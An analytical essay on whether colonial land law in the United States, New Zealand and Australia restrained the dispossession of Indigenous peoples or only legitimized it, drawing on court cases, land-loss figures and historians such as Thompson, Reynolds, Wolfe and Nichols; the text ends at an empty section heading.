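# Whether colonial law restrained the taking of Indigenous land or only legitimized it

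## Land, law and the meaning of restraint

Between the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries, European settlers and their descendants took over most of the land that Indigenous peoples had held in what are now the United States, New Zealand and Australia. This dispossession came about through force, pressured sales and legal rules, often in combination. Governments seldom relied on force alone. They drew lines that settlers were not to cross, forbade private purchases, appointed officials to defend Indigenous people and promised yearly payments for land given up. Historians and lawyers disagree about what this law achieved. Some think it slowed the taking or made it less violent. Others think it only made conquest look lawful. A third view is that law followed the balance of power and protected Indigenous land only while its owners were strong.

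### How much land changed hands

Farrell, Burow and colleagues made the fullest count of tribal land loss in the United States in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021), using treaty records, land dispute files and tribes' own publications. They found that tribes once had a documented presence on 7,011,450 square kilometres of the contiguous United States. Today tribes have a recognized presence on 426,598 square kilometres, a fall of 93.9%. Tribes often shared territory, and counting each tribe's land separately puts the loss at 98.9%. Of the tribes in the data, 42.1% have no recognized land at all.

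The loss was near-total on any reading, but the exact figures are less reliable because the method is rough in places. The researchers credited a tribe with the whole of any county in which it had territory, but measured present-day land by much smaller census units, which exaggerates the loss for a tribe that held only part of a county. Gaps in the historical record lead to an underestimate, and the present-day total includes statistical areas in Oklahoma as well as reservations.

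Māori still held most of New Zealand when Britain proclaimed sovereignty in 1840. By 1920 they owned around 8% of it, according to Tupu.nz, a website about Māori land.

The Productivity Commission's *Socio-economic outcome area 15* (2024) reports that 16.1% of Australia was owned or controlled by Indigenous corporations, or held by governments exclusively for Indigenous use, in June 2024. Dispossession was almost complete before governments began to return land in 1966, so this figure includes land lost and later regained and doesn't measure how much Aboriginal people kept. By the Commission's broader count, Indigenous people had some legal right or interest in 4,213,978 square kilometres in June 2023, more than half the continent. Many of those rights fall well short of ownership. As the National Indigenous Times' *Who really owns Australia* explains, they can coexist with other people's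 rights over the same land, such as a pastoral lease.

### Governing land and owning it

Sovereignty is the right to govern a territory, and property is the right to own land in it. A colonial power could claim sovereignty over a region and still accept that the people living there owned the land. Stuart Banner, a law professor, built his history *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) partly on this distinction. As Carson (2006) summarizes it in a review, early English settlers took Indian farming, villages and government as signs of ownership, though not necessarily of sovereignty. On that view, the settlers claimed the right to rule but still had to buy the land.

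The right to govern land and the right to own it are connected, because whoever governs also decides what the courts will treat as property. Indians sold land under rules they had no part in writing. The historian Eric Foner (2006), reviewing *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, considers this control over the legal system as important a form of power as armies.

Customary title (also native, Indian or aboriginal title) is ownership under an Indigenous people's own law, to the extent that colonial law recognized it. Much of the dispute over colonial land law is about how far that recognition went. Chief Justice John Marshall gave the classic American answer in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823). The plaintiffs claimed land that chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations had sold to private buyers in 1773 and 1775. Marshall accepted that the tribes had rightfully possessed the land, but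 ruled against the plaintiffs. He held that discovery had given the European sovereign the ultimate title to the land and the sole right to acquire it from its inhabitants. Indians kept a right of occupancy, which allowed them to stay on the land and use it as they chose, but not to pass full ownership to whomever they pleased.

In *Mabo v Queensland (No. 2)* (1992), Justice Brennan of Australia's High Court held that customary title had survived the arrival of British sovereignty. The Crown had acquired only a "radical title", an underlying title that gave it the power to grant land or take it for its own use. Indigenous law and custom determined who held customary title and what rights came with it. Brennan added that sovereignty also allowed the Crown to end customary title by any valid act inconsistent with it.

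Lawyers call the legal ending of customary title extinguishment, and governments brought it about by purchase, treaty, statute or conquest. Marshall named purchase and conquest as the two methods open to the discovering nation. Brennan writes that a grant of freehold to a settler was enough, as was the Crown's use of the land for a road, a railway or a post office. The holders did not have to agree. Courts did, however, require a "clear and plain intention" to extinguish, a test that *Brennan On Extinguishment* traces to North American cases. New Zealand governments treated Māori title as covering the whole country and held that the Crown had to extinguish it, usually by purchase, before granting land to settlers. Boast notes in *Te tango whenua*, an entry in the encyclopedia Te Ara, that some judges and legal scholars disagreed and thought the Crown already owned at least the land it regarded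 as "waste".

Extinguishment and dispossession can each happen without the other. From 1865 New Zealand's Native Land Court converted Māori customary title into freehold. An owner who went through the court lost the customary title but kept the land, at least until he sold it, and the new title made selling much easier. A squatter could also drive people off land they still had a good legal claim to.

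A cession is a treaty or deed by which an Indigenous people gave up land to a government. The word covers both freely negotiated sales and terms signed after a defeat, so a cession alone proves little about consent. In 1794 American troops under Anthony Wayne defeated an Indian force at the Battle of Fallen Timbers. The treaty that followed transferred most of Ohio and Indiana to the federal government for a fee, and Foner asks whether to call this a purchase or a conquest.

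### The parties and their instruments

The people taking the land had different aims. The imperial government in London generally wanted to avoid wars with Indigenous nations, and it had good reason not to offend potential Indian allies while France was competing for them. Local governments were closer to the people who wanted land. In 1779 Virginia, by then in revolt against Britain, declared that it alone could buy land from Indians within its borders, and in the same legislative session it opened an office to sell land in Kentucky. By Marshall's account, Indians then claimed and possessed every acre of Kentucky. Independence ended London's authority. The new federal government answered to voters who wanted Indian land, and it expected to raise much of its income by reselling that land to farmers.

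Settlers and speculators could break colonial land law and still depend on it. George Washington told his agents to buy as much western Indian land as they could and to keep the purchases secret because they were illegal. Before 1840, businessmen from New South Wales made deals with Māori chiefs, and Boast suggests they probably hoped British rule would turn weak claims into secure ones. Such speculators gained nothing from lawlessness, because they ultimately wanted titles that a court would uphold. They did not always get them. William Spain, a government commissioner, examined the pre-1840 purchases of the New Zealand Company, a private colonizing venture, and accepted its claims at Wellington and Nelson but rejected others.

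The Indigenous nations, tribes and confederacies that held the land had their own aims and did not act as one. Some sold land to cement an alliance with a European power or to obtain goods that only settlers could supply. They also bargained. A colonial land dealer of the 1760s complained that Indians had become so "tenacious of their property" that he could hardly buy without overpaying. Māori who made early agreements with Europeans may have meant to let newcomers share the land while keeping their own rights in it. Siding with the government did not guarantee that a tribe would keep its land. After the New Zealand wars of the 1860s, the government confiscated land from tribes that had fought as its allies as well as from those that had fought against it.

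One of the four legal instruments that recur throughout this history is the boundary line, which marked off land that settlers could not lawfully enter or buy. Britain drew the most famous one along the Appalachian mountains in the Royal Proclamation of 1763.

Pre-emption was the rule that only the Crown, or later the US federal government, could buy land from its Indigenous owners. It created a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, who can hold the price down.

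Governments appointed officials called Protectors of Aborigines to defend Indigenous people's interests against settlers. These officials worked for the same authorities that granted settlers their land.

A treaty annuity was a yearly payment, in goods or money, that a government promised in return for ceded land. Because it spread the price over many years, its value to the sellers depended on whether the government kept paying.

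### Five measures of restraint

To ask whether these instruments "worked" is too vague, because a law may do well on one count and badly on another. Restraint here means an effect on the taking itself. Legitimation is an effect on how the taking is seen, when a law makes a seizure appear rightful to those who carry it out or profit from it. Restraint breaks down into five questions that evidence can bear on:

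1. Did Indigenous people keep more land than they would have kept without the law?
2. Did they lose it later?
3. Did fewer people die or flee in the process?
4. Did the sellers get a better price?
5. Did the law leave them, or their descendants, a claim that a court or government would later honour?

New Zealand shows why it helps to separate these questions. By 1865 the Crown and the New Zealand Company had bought nearly 99% of the South Island, according to NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000*. Ngāi Tahu, the tribe that held most of it, signed its land away in a series of deeds between 1844 and 1864. In Waikato and Taranaki, in the North Island, the government confiscated large areas after a war. The South Island's record is better than theirs on the third question. It is very poor on the first two, since almost all the land was sold within a generation, and Boast describes the prices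 that the government's chief land buyer offered Māori in these years as low. The fifth question took far longer to settle, as the Crown had failed to set aside adequate reserves for Ngāi Tahu and the tribe pursued that grievance until a settlement in 1998.

A historian cannot read any of the five answers straight from the record, because each one compares what happened with what would have happened without the law. The American loss of 93.9% is equally compatible with a body of law that did nothing and one that delayed the loss by fifty years. Comparing places that had a given law with places that did not can mislead, because governments did not distribute laws at random. The absence of treaties in Australia is an example. A Parliament of Australia research paper (2022–23) reports that the epidemic of 1789 is believed to have killed up to 70% of Aboriginal people around Sydney, and argues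 that disease removed any political need to negotiate with the survivors. If Aboriginal people then lost their land faster than others did, the lack of treaties, the epidemic or both could be the cause.

### Motive and effect

Arguments about colonial law often confuse what lawmakers wanted with what their laws did. Laws made for bad or selfish reasons can still restrain the taking of land. After independence, the United States at first treated Indians who had sided with Britain as having forfeited their land, and proposed to pay nothing for it. This led to expensive fighting, and by the 1790s the government had gone back to buying. One member of Congress argued that winning the Indians' goodwill would cost less than paying men to destroy them. This motive was hardly benevolent, but a government that buys land to save money may still take it more slowly, and kill fewer people, than one that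 seizes it.

Good motives do not guarantee that a law will restrain the taking of land. Boast thinks officials probably brought pre-emption, the Crown's exclusive right to buy Māori land, to New Zealand because it was standard practice in British colonies, and that they meant it at least in part to protect Māori from private buyers. It also allowed the government to buy land cheaply, resell it to settlers at a higher price, and use the profit to help pay for bringing in more settlers.

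A single law could both restrain the taking of Indigenous land and legitimize it. In June 1835 the settler John Batman signed a treaty with eight Aboriginal leaders that was meant to give him the land around Port Phillip, in what is now Victoria. According to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *John Batman's Treaty*, Richard Bourke, the governor of New South Wales, disallowed it because the land would have passed to a private person instead of the Crown and because the treaty implied that Aboriginal people owned it. In *Governor Bourke's Proclamation 1835 (UK)*, signed that August, he declared every such bargain void against the rights of the Crown and warned that anyone holding land under one without a government licence was a trespasser.

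On paper, at least, this was a real prohibition for settlers in Batman's position, and it closed off one way private buyers might have acquired Aboriginal land very cheaply. But Bourke also described the land as "vacant Lands of the Crown", although Batman had just bargained with people who lived there. He left the government free to license any settlers it liked and gave Aboriginal people no say in the choice. Many people at the time thought Aboriginal people had rights in the land, and an 1837 House of Commons report agreed. Even so, as the Museum of Australian Democracy notes, Australian law almost always followed Bourke's principle until the *Mabo* decision of 1992.

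## The case that law restrained the taking of land

The best argument that law restrained the taking of Indigenous land comes from a book about England, E. P. Thompson's *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). Thompson, a Marxist historian, studied the Black Act of 1723, by which Parliament extended the death penalty to deer stealing, tree cutting and other offences. The Act grew out of a struggle over land, as landowners enclosed commons where villagers had long held rights to graze animals, cut turf and forage. Cole explains in *An Unqualified Human Good* (2001) that the villagers lost those rights for little or no compensation, and exercising them became a crime.

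Thompson thought the Act indefensible, and his book describes how a ruling class bent the law to take what it wanted. But in a short afterword, he argued that law had also restrained the powerful.

### Thompson's argument

U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The rhetoric and the rules of a society* reprints much of the afterword. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Rulers want to justify their power, partly to the people they govern and partly to themselves.
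2. Law can supply that justification only while it looks fair. Most people have a strong sense of justice where their own interests are at stake, and an openly rigged court convinces none of them.
3. Courts cannot go on looking fair without following their own rules, which sometimes means deciding against the powerful.
4. Legal rules are general in form. English landowners had used them as protection against the Crown, and could not then reserve them for their own class.
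5. Rulers who openly broke the rules would lose the justification, and would also endanger their own property, which rested on the same rules.

People who govern through law must therefore accept some limits on what they do. In Thompson's phrase, England's rulers became "prisoners of their own rhetoric". He added that after years of study, some lawyers believed in their procedures.

Thompson's examples are modest. Copyholders, tenants whose rights rested on the custom of a manor, occasionally won a case. From the 1790s the government passed a series of repressive acts against radicals, but he thought it eventually gave way because the alternative was to rule by force and repudiate 150 years of constitutional government.

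Thompson called the rule of law "an unqualified human good", which dismayed many of his colleagues on the left. Cole argues that he meant something narrow by it: rules that actually limit rulers and apply to rich and poor alike, whatever the rules say. A harsh law could pass this test, and so could pre-emption if both officials and settlers kept to it.

Even two of the critics Cole discusses allow that law can restrain power. The legal historian Morton Horwitz accepted that it does, but complained that it also restrains the benevolent use of power. Adrian Merritt argued that small legal victories keep the poor quiet while the system goes on serving the rich. That may be true of the system overall, but such a victory can still let a villager keep a field, even if the judge's motive was to look impartial.

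Thompson's own case is a worse problem for applying his argument to colonial land, because the villagers mostly lost. He says that law gave the rulers a "superb instrument" for redefining property to their advantage. The legal limits he describes mainly restrained arbitrary imprisonment, torture and the use of troops against crowds. His evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that law made the taking less violent than to the claim that it reduced how much landowners took.

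### Settler hostility

Settlers and speculators fought protective rules, from the land companies that lobbied against the 1763 boundary line to Australia's squatters, who grazed their animals on land they did not own. This opposition is hard to explain if the rules were only for show, since people seldom spend money and political effort fighting rules that do not hinder them.

*The Mabo Judgment in the Light of Imperial Land Policy*, by the historian Henry Reynolds (1993), gives two Australian examples. After the government rejected John Batman's treaty, his backers in the Port Phillip Association kept fighting the decision, and their agent obtained opinions from four leading British lawyers. The lawyers agreed that Aboriginal people had rights in the land but still found against the Association. Under the main opinion, Aboriginal owners had only a restricted power to sell. The second example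 dates from 1849, when officials in London drafting a rule to keep grazing land open to Aboriginal people worded it to disguise its purpose, because colonists had been in uproar over land only a few years before.

This argument is good evidence that the rules burdened colonists, but weaker evidence about who benefited. Batman's backers lost their purchase, but the Aboriginal people living at Port Phillip did not keep the land as a result. The squatters' campaign of the 1840s was mostly a quarrel with the Crown and had little to do with Aboriginal rights. George Augustus Robinson, the Chief Protector of Aborigines at Port Phillip, complained that in all the years of public argument about squatters' rights, nobody had recognized an Aboriginal claim to a share of the land.

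Evasion is harder to interpret than campaigns for repeal. A settler who hid a purchase feared the rule, but one who broke it openly for years and lost nothing did not. Campaigns for repeal are better evidence of restraint than either kind of evasion, since they suggest that ignoring the rule had become too risky or too expensive.

### Legal doctrine as a weapon against empire

Critics of empire could also use the legal ideas that justified it. Andrew Fitzmaurice (2014), in *Beyond "terra nullius"*, traces the history of "occupation", the Roman law principle that a thing belonging to nobody becomes the property of the first person to take it. He considers occupation the most important justification for modern European empires. Colonizers said that non-European peoples had no property, or no sovereignty, and that their land was therefore open to occupation.

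But the principle only allows the taking of things that have no owner. Anyone who could show that the inhabitants had occupied the land first could use it against the colonizers. Fitzmaurice, in *Sovereignty, Property and Empire, 1500–2000*, finds that occupation was one of the main tools Europeans used to express grave doubts about the justice of empire. This fits Thompson's fourth premise, that rulers cannot keep a general rule for their own use.

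Fitzmaurice notes that settlers in the American colonies also relied on the doctrine of occupation, using it to claim land against both the Indians and the British Crown. Because the doctrine could support the empire, its critics and the settlers, it did not determine who kept the land. Fitzmaurice's finding does rule out the idea that legal argument always favoured conquest. But legal argument restrained the taking of land only if an official or judge accepted the critics' version of the doctrine and acted on it.

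### What London recognized and colonists ignored

Reynolds argues that this happened in the Colonial Office, the London department that oversaw the colonies. He thinks British officials of the 1830s and 1840s knew that Australia was not *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, although historians and judges long treated it that way. In the early years of New South Wales, Governor King had already told his successor that he had always considered Aboriginal people the real proprietors of the soil.

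Reynolds reads the rejection of Batman's treaty as evidence that law restrained the taking of land. In 1971 an Australian judge took the rejection as proof that Aboriginal people had nothing to sell. But in the Colonial Office files, the main reason for it is pre-emption, the Crown's exclusive right to buy, which makes little sense if there was nothing to buy. Governor Bourke's description of the land as vacant is harder to reconcile with Reynolds's account, and the colonists saw Bourke's wording rather than the reasoning in the files.

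Officials at first expected settlers to farm small fields near the towns, and planned to compensate Aboriginal people with reserves. Wool growing ended that plan because flocks needed huge areas of grassland, and the government began to license a spread of settlement that it could not stop. When a report by Robinson reached London in 1847, Earl Grey, the minister for the colonies, wrote that the governor must see that Aboriginal people were not driven off the grazing country. He thought they might otherwise be exterminated.

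Grey set out his solution in a dispatch of February 1848. A pastoral lease would give the squatter an exclusive right to graze animals and cultivate what land he needed, but Aboriginal people would keep their right to hunt and gather food on the same land. Colonial lawyers said this needed further authority, so in July 1849 the government issued an Order in Council, a decree with the force of law.

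The Order's wording was vague and did not mention Aboriginal people. One official objected that it should define their access, but Grey thought a dispatch explaining the Order would be enough. The dispatch was for officials only. Thompson's mechanism works badly here, because a government can hardly be held to a promise it has not made in public. Later readers, including a judge in the *Mabo* case, took the Order to mean that Grey had declined to protect Aboriginal rights.

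Western Australia published a rule in December 1850 that no pastoral lease could stop Aboriginal people from entering the land to seek food in their accustomed way. South Australian leases also reserved Aboriginal people's right to use springs and surface water and to build shelters. The Western Australian government still took its rule seriously in 1888, when its Colonial Secretary told an official in the north that the conditions "must be upheld or an injustice will be done the natives".

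Even so, squatters went on driving Aboriginal people off the runs. Reynolds accepts this but replies that the squatters were breaking the law, as Grey had told the governor of New South Wales in 1850. An unenforced right did not prevent or delay the loss of these people's land. It could still matter to their descendants, because a right that nobody has validly ended may support a later claim. Reynolds believes London tried to preserve that possibility in 1855, when it gave the colonies control of Crown land on condition that they honoured existing contracts and promises.

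Reynolds had a practical purpose in making this case. According to The Advocate, a Canadian lawyers' magazine, he wrote his earlier book *The Law of the Land* with judges in mind, and the *Mabo* court cited it several times. That purpose is a reason to check how he interprets the Colonial Office memos, but he quotes them in enough detail to leave little doubt that Grey meant to protect Aboriginal access. The memos are much weaker evidence of what happened on the runs.

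In South Australia, a governor could recognize Aboriginal people's rights in land without granting them ownership. SA History Hub reports that colonists ignored the British government's promises on Aboriginal rights until Governor George Gawler arrived with a new Protector. In 1840 Gawler upheld Aboriginal people's hereditary rights in land, but he refused to make treaties of cession, saying that negotiating them would put Aboriginal people at a disadvantage. He wanted reserves held in trust until Aboriginal people used the land as Europeans did. The Crown kept legal title to the reserves, and Aboriginal people were often told that their grants were a privilege, not a right.

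### Does Thompson's argument hold in a colony?

Thompson's argument depends on rulers caring about the opinion of some audience. In England that audience included the ruled. Many poor people had small property or use rights and could sometimes find a lawyer and go to court. In a settler colony the government depended mainly on the settlers. If the Indigenous people losing their land could not testify, vote or sue, courts could still look fair to everyone who mattered politically without ever ruling in Indigenous people's favour.

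Colonial law in Australia came close to only legitimizing the taking of land. For decades colonial courts refused to hear most Aboriginal witnesses. In 1847 the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that the colony's waste lands had belonged to the Crown since 1788. Reynolds blames colonial judges for drifting from British legal opinion, but by 1889 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the colonies, was describing Australia at settlement as practically unoccupied.

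Historians of India have objected to Thompson on broader grounds. Brown (2017), in *"An Unqualified Human Good"? On Rule of Law, Globalization, and Imperialism*, reports that Ranajit Guha accused Thompson of mistaking one nation's experience for a universal achievement, while D. A. Washbrook thought India too different for the comparison to work. Sharma, in *The rule of law and racial difference in the British Empire*, examines how Britain used the rule of law to establish and legitimize its colonial rule.

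Many colonized people could and did sue in colonial courts. Brown points out that colonial courts in many places complained of too many local litigants. In Punjab, David Gilmartin found that courts challenged the government just often enough for people to see the law as an authority above the whims of officials. Elizabeth Kolsky, who studied white violence against Indians, concluded that the legal system was neither equal nor impartial but still restricted the worst abuses. A litigant who lost locally could sometimes appeal as far as the Privy Council. Indigenous communities in colonial Mexico also went to court to defend their land.

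This shows that Thompson's argument can work outside England, but not that it works where settlers wanted the land for themselves. Brown draws mostly on colonies such as India and Sudan, and acknowledges that British rule in the settler colonies had a significantly different character. A government that rules a large population through courts has a reason to keep local people using them, but squatters who wanted empty grassland did not.

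Defenders of the restraint view can also look for Thompson's audience in Britain. In 1834 the House of Commons unanimously called for justice towards the native inhabitants of the colonies, at the urging of Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leader of the campaign against slavery. Grey and his officials had to answer to Parliament, and their private memos suggest that they shared some of its concern. On this view, the British government could restrain settlers even where Aboriginal people had no voice, but only as far as its orders reached. James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office, doubted that they reached far and thought any attempt to coerce the squatters by statute would fail.

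### What the record would have to show

Supporters of this position need to show that governments enforced protective rules even when doing so harmed settlers' interests or their own, by evicting trespassers, refusing grants or prosecuting people who killed Indigenous people. Dispatches expressing humane intentions are not enough, though supporters do not have to show that Indigenous people kept most of their land. If the rules mattered, settlers should also have taken land faster once a rule lapsed, or once London handed control of land to the settlers' own parliaments.

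If law restrained the taking of land, each of the main legal instruments should have had a specific effect. The 1763 line should have delayed settlement beyond the mountains. Pre-emption should have left Indigenous owners with more land or better prices than sales to private buyers would have. Protectors should have reduced violence in their districts, and governments should have paid treaty annuities even when the recipients could no longer threaten them. If officials dropped these rules whenever enough settlers wanted the land, Thompson's argument fails in the colonies, whatever its merits in England.

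## The case that law only legitimized the taking of land

Alexis de Tocqueville, the Frenchman who wrote *Democracy in America*, saw the United States expel the Choctaws from their homeland under the Indian Removal Act of 1830. In a passage quoted in *Theft Is Property! The Recursive Logic of Dispossession* (Nichols, 2017), he wrote that the Spanish, for all their atrocities, had neither exterminated the Indians nor stripped them of all their rights. He said the Americans had done both, legally and without bloodshed, and concluded that "it is impossible to destroy men with more respect for the laws of humanity."

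Thompson argued that rulers who govern through law must sometimes lose under it. But if Tocqueville was right, the American government could follow its own rules closely and still get the land. Some writers who share Tocqueville's view think law only made the taking look rightful. Others go further and argue that law was itself one of the means governments used to take the land.

### Conquest in legal language

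In *The American Indian in Western Legal Thought* (1990), the legal scholar Robert A. Williams Jr. argues that law was the West's most effective instrument of empire, and he traces this use of law back to the medieval church. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV accepted that non-Christians could rightfully own land and govern themselves, but he also claimed the power to punish them for breaking natural law, the moral law that Christians thought binding on everyone. In the 1530s the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that the Indians of the Americas were the true owners of their land, but he listed grounds on which Spain could still make war on them, such as a refusal to admit travellers or missionaries. Both men made the rights of non-Christians conditional and left Europeans to judge whether the conditions had been broken.

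Williams places John Marshall's doctrine of Indian title in the same tradition. According to *Property and Empire* (2007), Marshall's opinion of 1823 makes the taking of North America seem both lawful and inevitable. The opinion describes the Indians as having "necessarily receded" before the settlers' ploughs, like the deer and the forests, as if nobody in particular had driven them out. Yet Marshall also wrote that conquest gives a title "which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny", which is an odd admission if the opinion was meant to disguise conquest. It better supports the narrower claim that American judges would not question the source of their government's title, however they described it.

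Williams shows what lawyers could justify, but he is less persuasive on how much land changed hands because of their arguments. Critics of the Spanish conquest could also use Vitoria's work, much as Fitzmaurice found that critics of later empires used the doctrine of occupation.

### Treaties as a means of removal

Between 1831 and 1871 the United States removed hundreds of Indian peoples from their homelands. In *Against the Intentional Fallacy*, the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe (2012) points out that hardly any had to leave before some of their members had signed a treaty. He thinks this pattern is too regular for the treaties to have been a protection that officials abused. Treaties were part of the procedure for removing people. To get a signature, the government had to accept that an Indian nation had the authority to give up its land, so recognizing Indian sovereignty helped the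 government take that land.

Wolfe argues that settler governments kept looking for ways to get rid of Indigenous societies, and calls this the "logic of elimination". He therefore regards purchase and treaty as means to the same end as force. Removal was one method. Later the United States divided tribal land into private plots, pressed Indians to assimilate and dissolved tribes, so the process continued long after the fighting had stopped.

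Historians who complain that the United States failed to live up to its own Indian law commit what Wolfe calls the intentional fallacy. They take the stated purposes of judges and officials at face value, so each loss of land looks like a failure of policy. Wolfe thinks this gives the government an alibi. He would judge a policy by its results when it has produced the same ones for generations.

His account also suggests a reply to Thompson. After the War of 1812 the Indian nations had no European ally left, and Thomas Jefferson had already written that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". Officials still kept up the formalities of diplomacy. Wolfe thinks they were speaking mainly to white Americans, whose competing ethnic groups needed to believe that the government dealt fairly with everyone. President Ulysses S. Grant, defending his reservation policy, warned that a system aimed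 at the extinction of a race would anger all Christendom and teach citizens to disregard human life and the rights of others. Such an audience probably wanted to hear humane principles and had little reason to check what happened on a reservation.

Wolfe's evidence could also mean that the law restrained officials. If they almost never removed a people without a signature, they may have felt unable to, and having to get one could at least delay removal. A small faction of Cherokees signed their nation's removal treaty in 1835 against the wishes of most of the nation, and soldiers did not force out the majority until 1838. The nation's consent was a sham, but the pattern Wolfe describes can't show whether the Cherokees would have lost their land sooner if the government had not needed a treaty.

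### Making property in order to take it

If recognizing Indian sovereignty helped the government, recognizing Indian property may have helped it too. The political theorist Robert Nichols argues this at length in *Theft Is Property!* (2020). He begins by defining ownership as an enforceable claim to keep other people away from something. Property is therefore a relation between people, and a government can create it without making any new object.

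Land in the legal sense is a bounded piece of the earth's surface treated as a unit. A title deed covers the rights to nearly everything on it, and the owner can sell those rights together to a stranger. Nichols says that most societies have had no such concept of land, and that colonizers often found none among the peoples of the Americas.

Colonial governments then recognized these peoples as owning property of this kind, but with only some of an owner's rights. A full owner can acquire land, use it and sell it. Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer, said in 1969 that the doctrine of discovery had taken away the tribes' title and given them "the right only to sell". Nichols builds on this remark, arguing that the tribes had gained a right on paper, but military conquest, settler pressure and discriminatory laws left them no way to benefit from it except by giving up the land.

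Nichols argues that the government created the property in the process of taking it, whereas theft normally requires property that already exists. Because a sale needs a seller, colonial law treated Indigenous people as owners chiefly when they were parting with their land. Later generations could then look back and call them the original owners. Nichols calls this dispossession "recursive", a term from mathematics and programming for procedures that build on their own results.

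One of Nichols's examples is the Dawes Act of 1887, under which the federal government divided tribal land into private plots. Over 47 years, about 90 million acres, an area slightly larger than Germany, passed from Indigenous nations to homesteaders. Nichols quotes the historian David Chang, who concludes that the policy both turned land into private property and took that property from Indians. New Zealand's Native Land Court, which made Māori land easier to sell, also fits the argument.

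Nichols compares the position of Indians with that of squatters on the American frontier. Between 1799 and 1838 Congress passed 33 special or temporary acts that gave squatters the first chance to buy the land they had occupied. Americans also called this right preemption, though it was separate from the government's exclusive right to buy land from Indians. Squatters who had broken the law could thus become full owners. Indians could not claim homesteads until 1865, and an 1875 act required Indian applicants to prove they had abandoned their tribes.

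As a description of legal doctrine, "the right only to sell" is an exaggeration. Marshall's right of occupancy included the use of the land. In 1789 Henry Knox, the secretary of war, wrote that the government could not take Indian land without free consent, except by conquest in a just war. A right to sell is also valuable to an owner who can refuse. Nichols's case therefore depends on whether Indigenous owners could refuse and keep the land. In a note, Nichols quotes Harvey Rosenthal's view that "the American right to buy always superseded the Indian right not to sell". Because Rosenthal says "always", a single lasting refusal in the historical record would disprove his claim.

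### Can people be robbed of what they never owned?

In 1844 the German philosopher Max Stirner attacked the anarchist slogan that property is theft. He argued that theft is possible only where property already exists, and that a man who draws water from the sea steals from nobody. Marx later made a similar criticism.

The same reasoning has reappeared in arguments about colonial history. The Australian writer Keith Windschuttle claimed that Aboriginal people had no conception of property in land. Aileen Moreton-Robinson, a scholar from the Goenpul people of Australia, points out that this would mean there was no theft and no need for a treaty. Indigenous people seem to face two bad options. They can claim to have owned land much as Europeans did, or they can deny it and apparently lose their grounds for complaint.

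Nichols replies that Stirner's order of events does not fit the colonies. Colonial governments imposed a system that treated land as property, under conditions that forced the people living on it to give that property up. These people lost the basis of their societies, whether or not they had thought of the land as something to own. He concludes that "what belongs to no one can in fact be stolen".

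This answers Windschuttle's main point by showing how people can be seriously wronged over land they did not previously own. A critic could still call the wrong coercion rather than theft. Nichols himself considers other names, such as uprooting, and discusses the Mohawk legal scholar Patricia Monture-Angus, who describes her people's relationship with the land as one of responsibility, not control. He keeps "theft" partly because many Indigenous communities describe their experience that way.

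Windschuttle's argument also has a simpler answer wherever people owned land under their own law, as the High Court accepted in *Mabo*. Nichols needs his longer argument only where a people had nothing resembling ownership. He accepts that colonization also involved much theft in the ordinary sense.

### Law as a weapon and as paperwork

The anthropologist John Comaroff uses the word "lawfare" for the effort to conquer and control Indigenous peoples by the coercive use of legal means. A licence, a court summons or a land register can achieve some of what a military expedition does while looking far more peaceful. This makes a fall in violence harder to interpret. If fewer people died in a district after magistrates arrived, the law may have protected them, or the government may have found a less bloody way to take the same land. Colonized people could also use the law to resist, as the litigants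 of Punjab and colonial Mexico did.

In *How Did Colonialism Dispossess?* (2004), the historical geographer Cole Harris asked how much law contributed to the taking of Indigenous land compared with other factors. He studied British Columbia, where the government allotted a tiny fraction of the land to Indigenous people as reserves and opened the rest to settlers, mostly without treaties. According to The Advocate, Harris identified the causes as physical violence, the imperial state, colonial culture and self-interest, with maps, numbers and the common law among the tools.

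Harris gives each of these a separate role. Physical force, backed by the state, first made it possible to take the land. Investors' interest in profit and settlers' need for a living kept the process going. Ideas about civilization and savagery, and about the proper use of land, supplied the moral justification. Maps, numbers and law then allowed officials to manage the result. Once a surveyor had drawn the edge of a reserve, for instance, an official could treat everything outside it as available for settlement.

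Harris attributes most of the legitimizing to culture and groups law mainly with maps and record-keeping. This counts against the claim that law *only* legitimized the taking, though it hardly makes law look better. It also suggests that colonizers could not have taken much land through law alone, because force had to come first.

### Why governments paid

The United States and New Zealand went on buying land they could have seized, which is hard to explain if law was only a cover for taking it. Governor Bourke's proclamation of 1835 gave settlers in Australia all the legal cover they needed, and it cost almost nothing.

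One reply is that buying was cheaper than fighting. According to Nichols, the Choctaws sold most of their land for $50,000 in 1805, and the Chickasaws gave up everything north of the Tennessee River for $20,000 soon after. He compares the agreements behind many such sales to predatory lending. In 1796 Congress had considered $2 an acre a reasonable minimum price for public land. At that rate, the government could recover the $20,000 it paid the Chickasaws by selling 10,000 acres, or about 40 square kilometres.

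Government purchase also protected settlers from one another. If anyone could buy from any chief, two buyers might hold deeds to the same valley, and neither could safely sell it or borrow against it. When the government did all the buying, every later owner's title came from a single source. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the private claimants lost to a man whose title came from the federal government. Secure titles mattered more because so much land was bought on credit. Under the Land Act of 1800, a buyer could acquire public land by putting down a twentieth of the price.

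The same point helps explain the settler hostility that supporters of the restraint view cite as evidence. Nichols describes government agents, squatters and speculators with conflicting aims, and a rule that favoured one group could seriously harm another. But they were competing over who would get the land, and Indigenous people usually lost it whichever group won.

If colonists bought land because war was expensive, then Indigenous people could make seizure expensive, which fits the view that law followed the balance of power. It would also mean that buying land prevented some deaths, which is a form of restraint.

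The argument from secure titles avoids both problems but has another. Settlers in Australia and most of British Columbia got secure titles from the Crown, although the Crown had bought nothing. They needed a single source of title, but that source did not have to pay the original owners. Defenders of the position can reply that the United States had been buying land for so long that existing titles depended on past purchases, and that stopping would have cast doubt on those titles. This reply is plausible, and it is close to Thompson's view that rulers were constrained by their own rules.

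### What supporters of this view should expect to find

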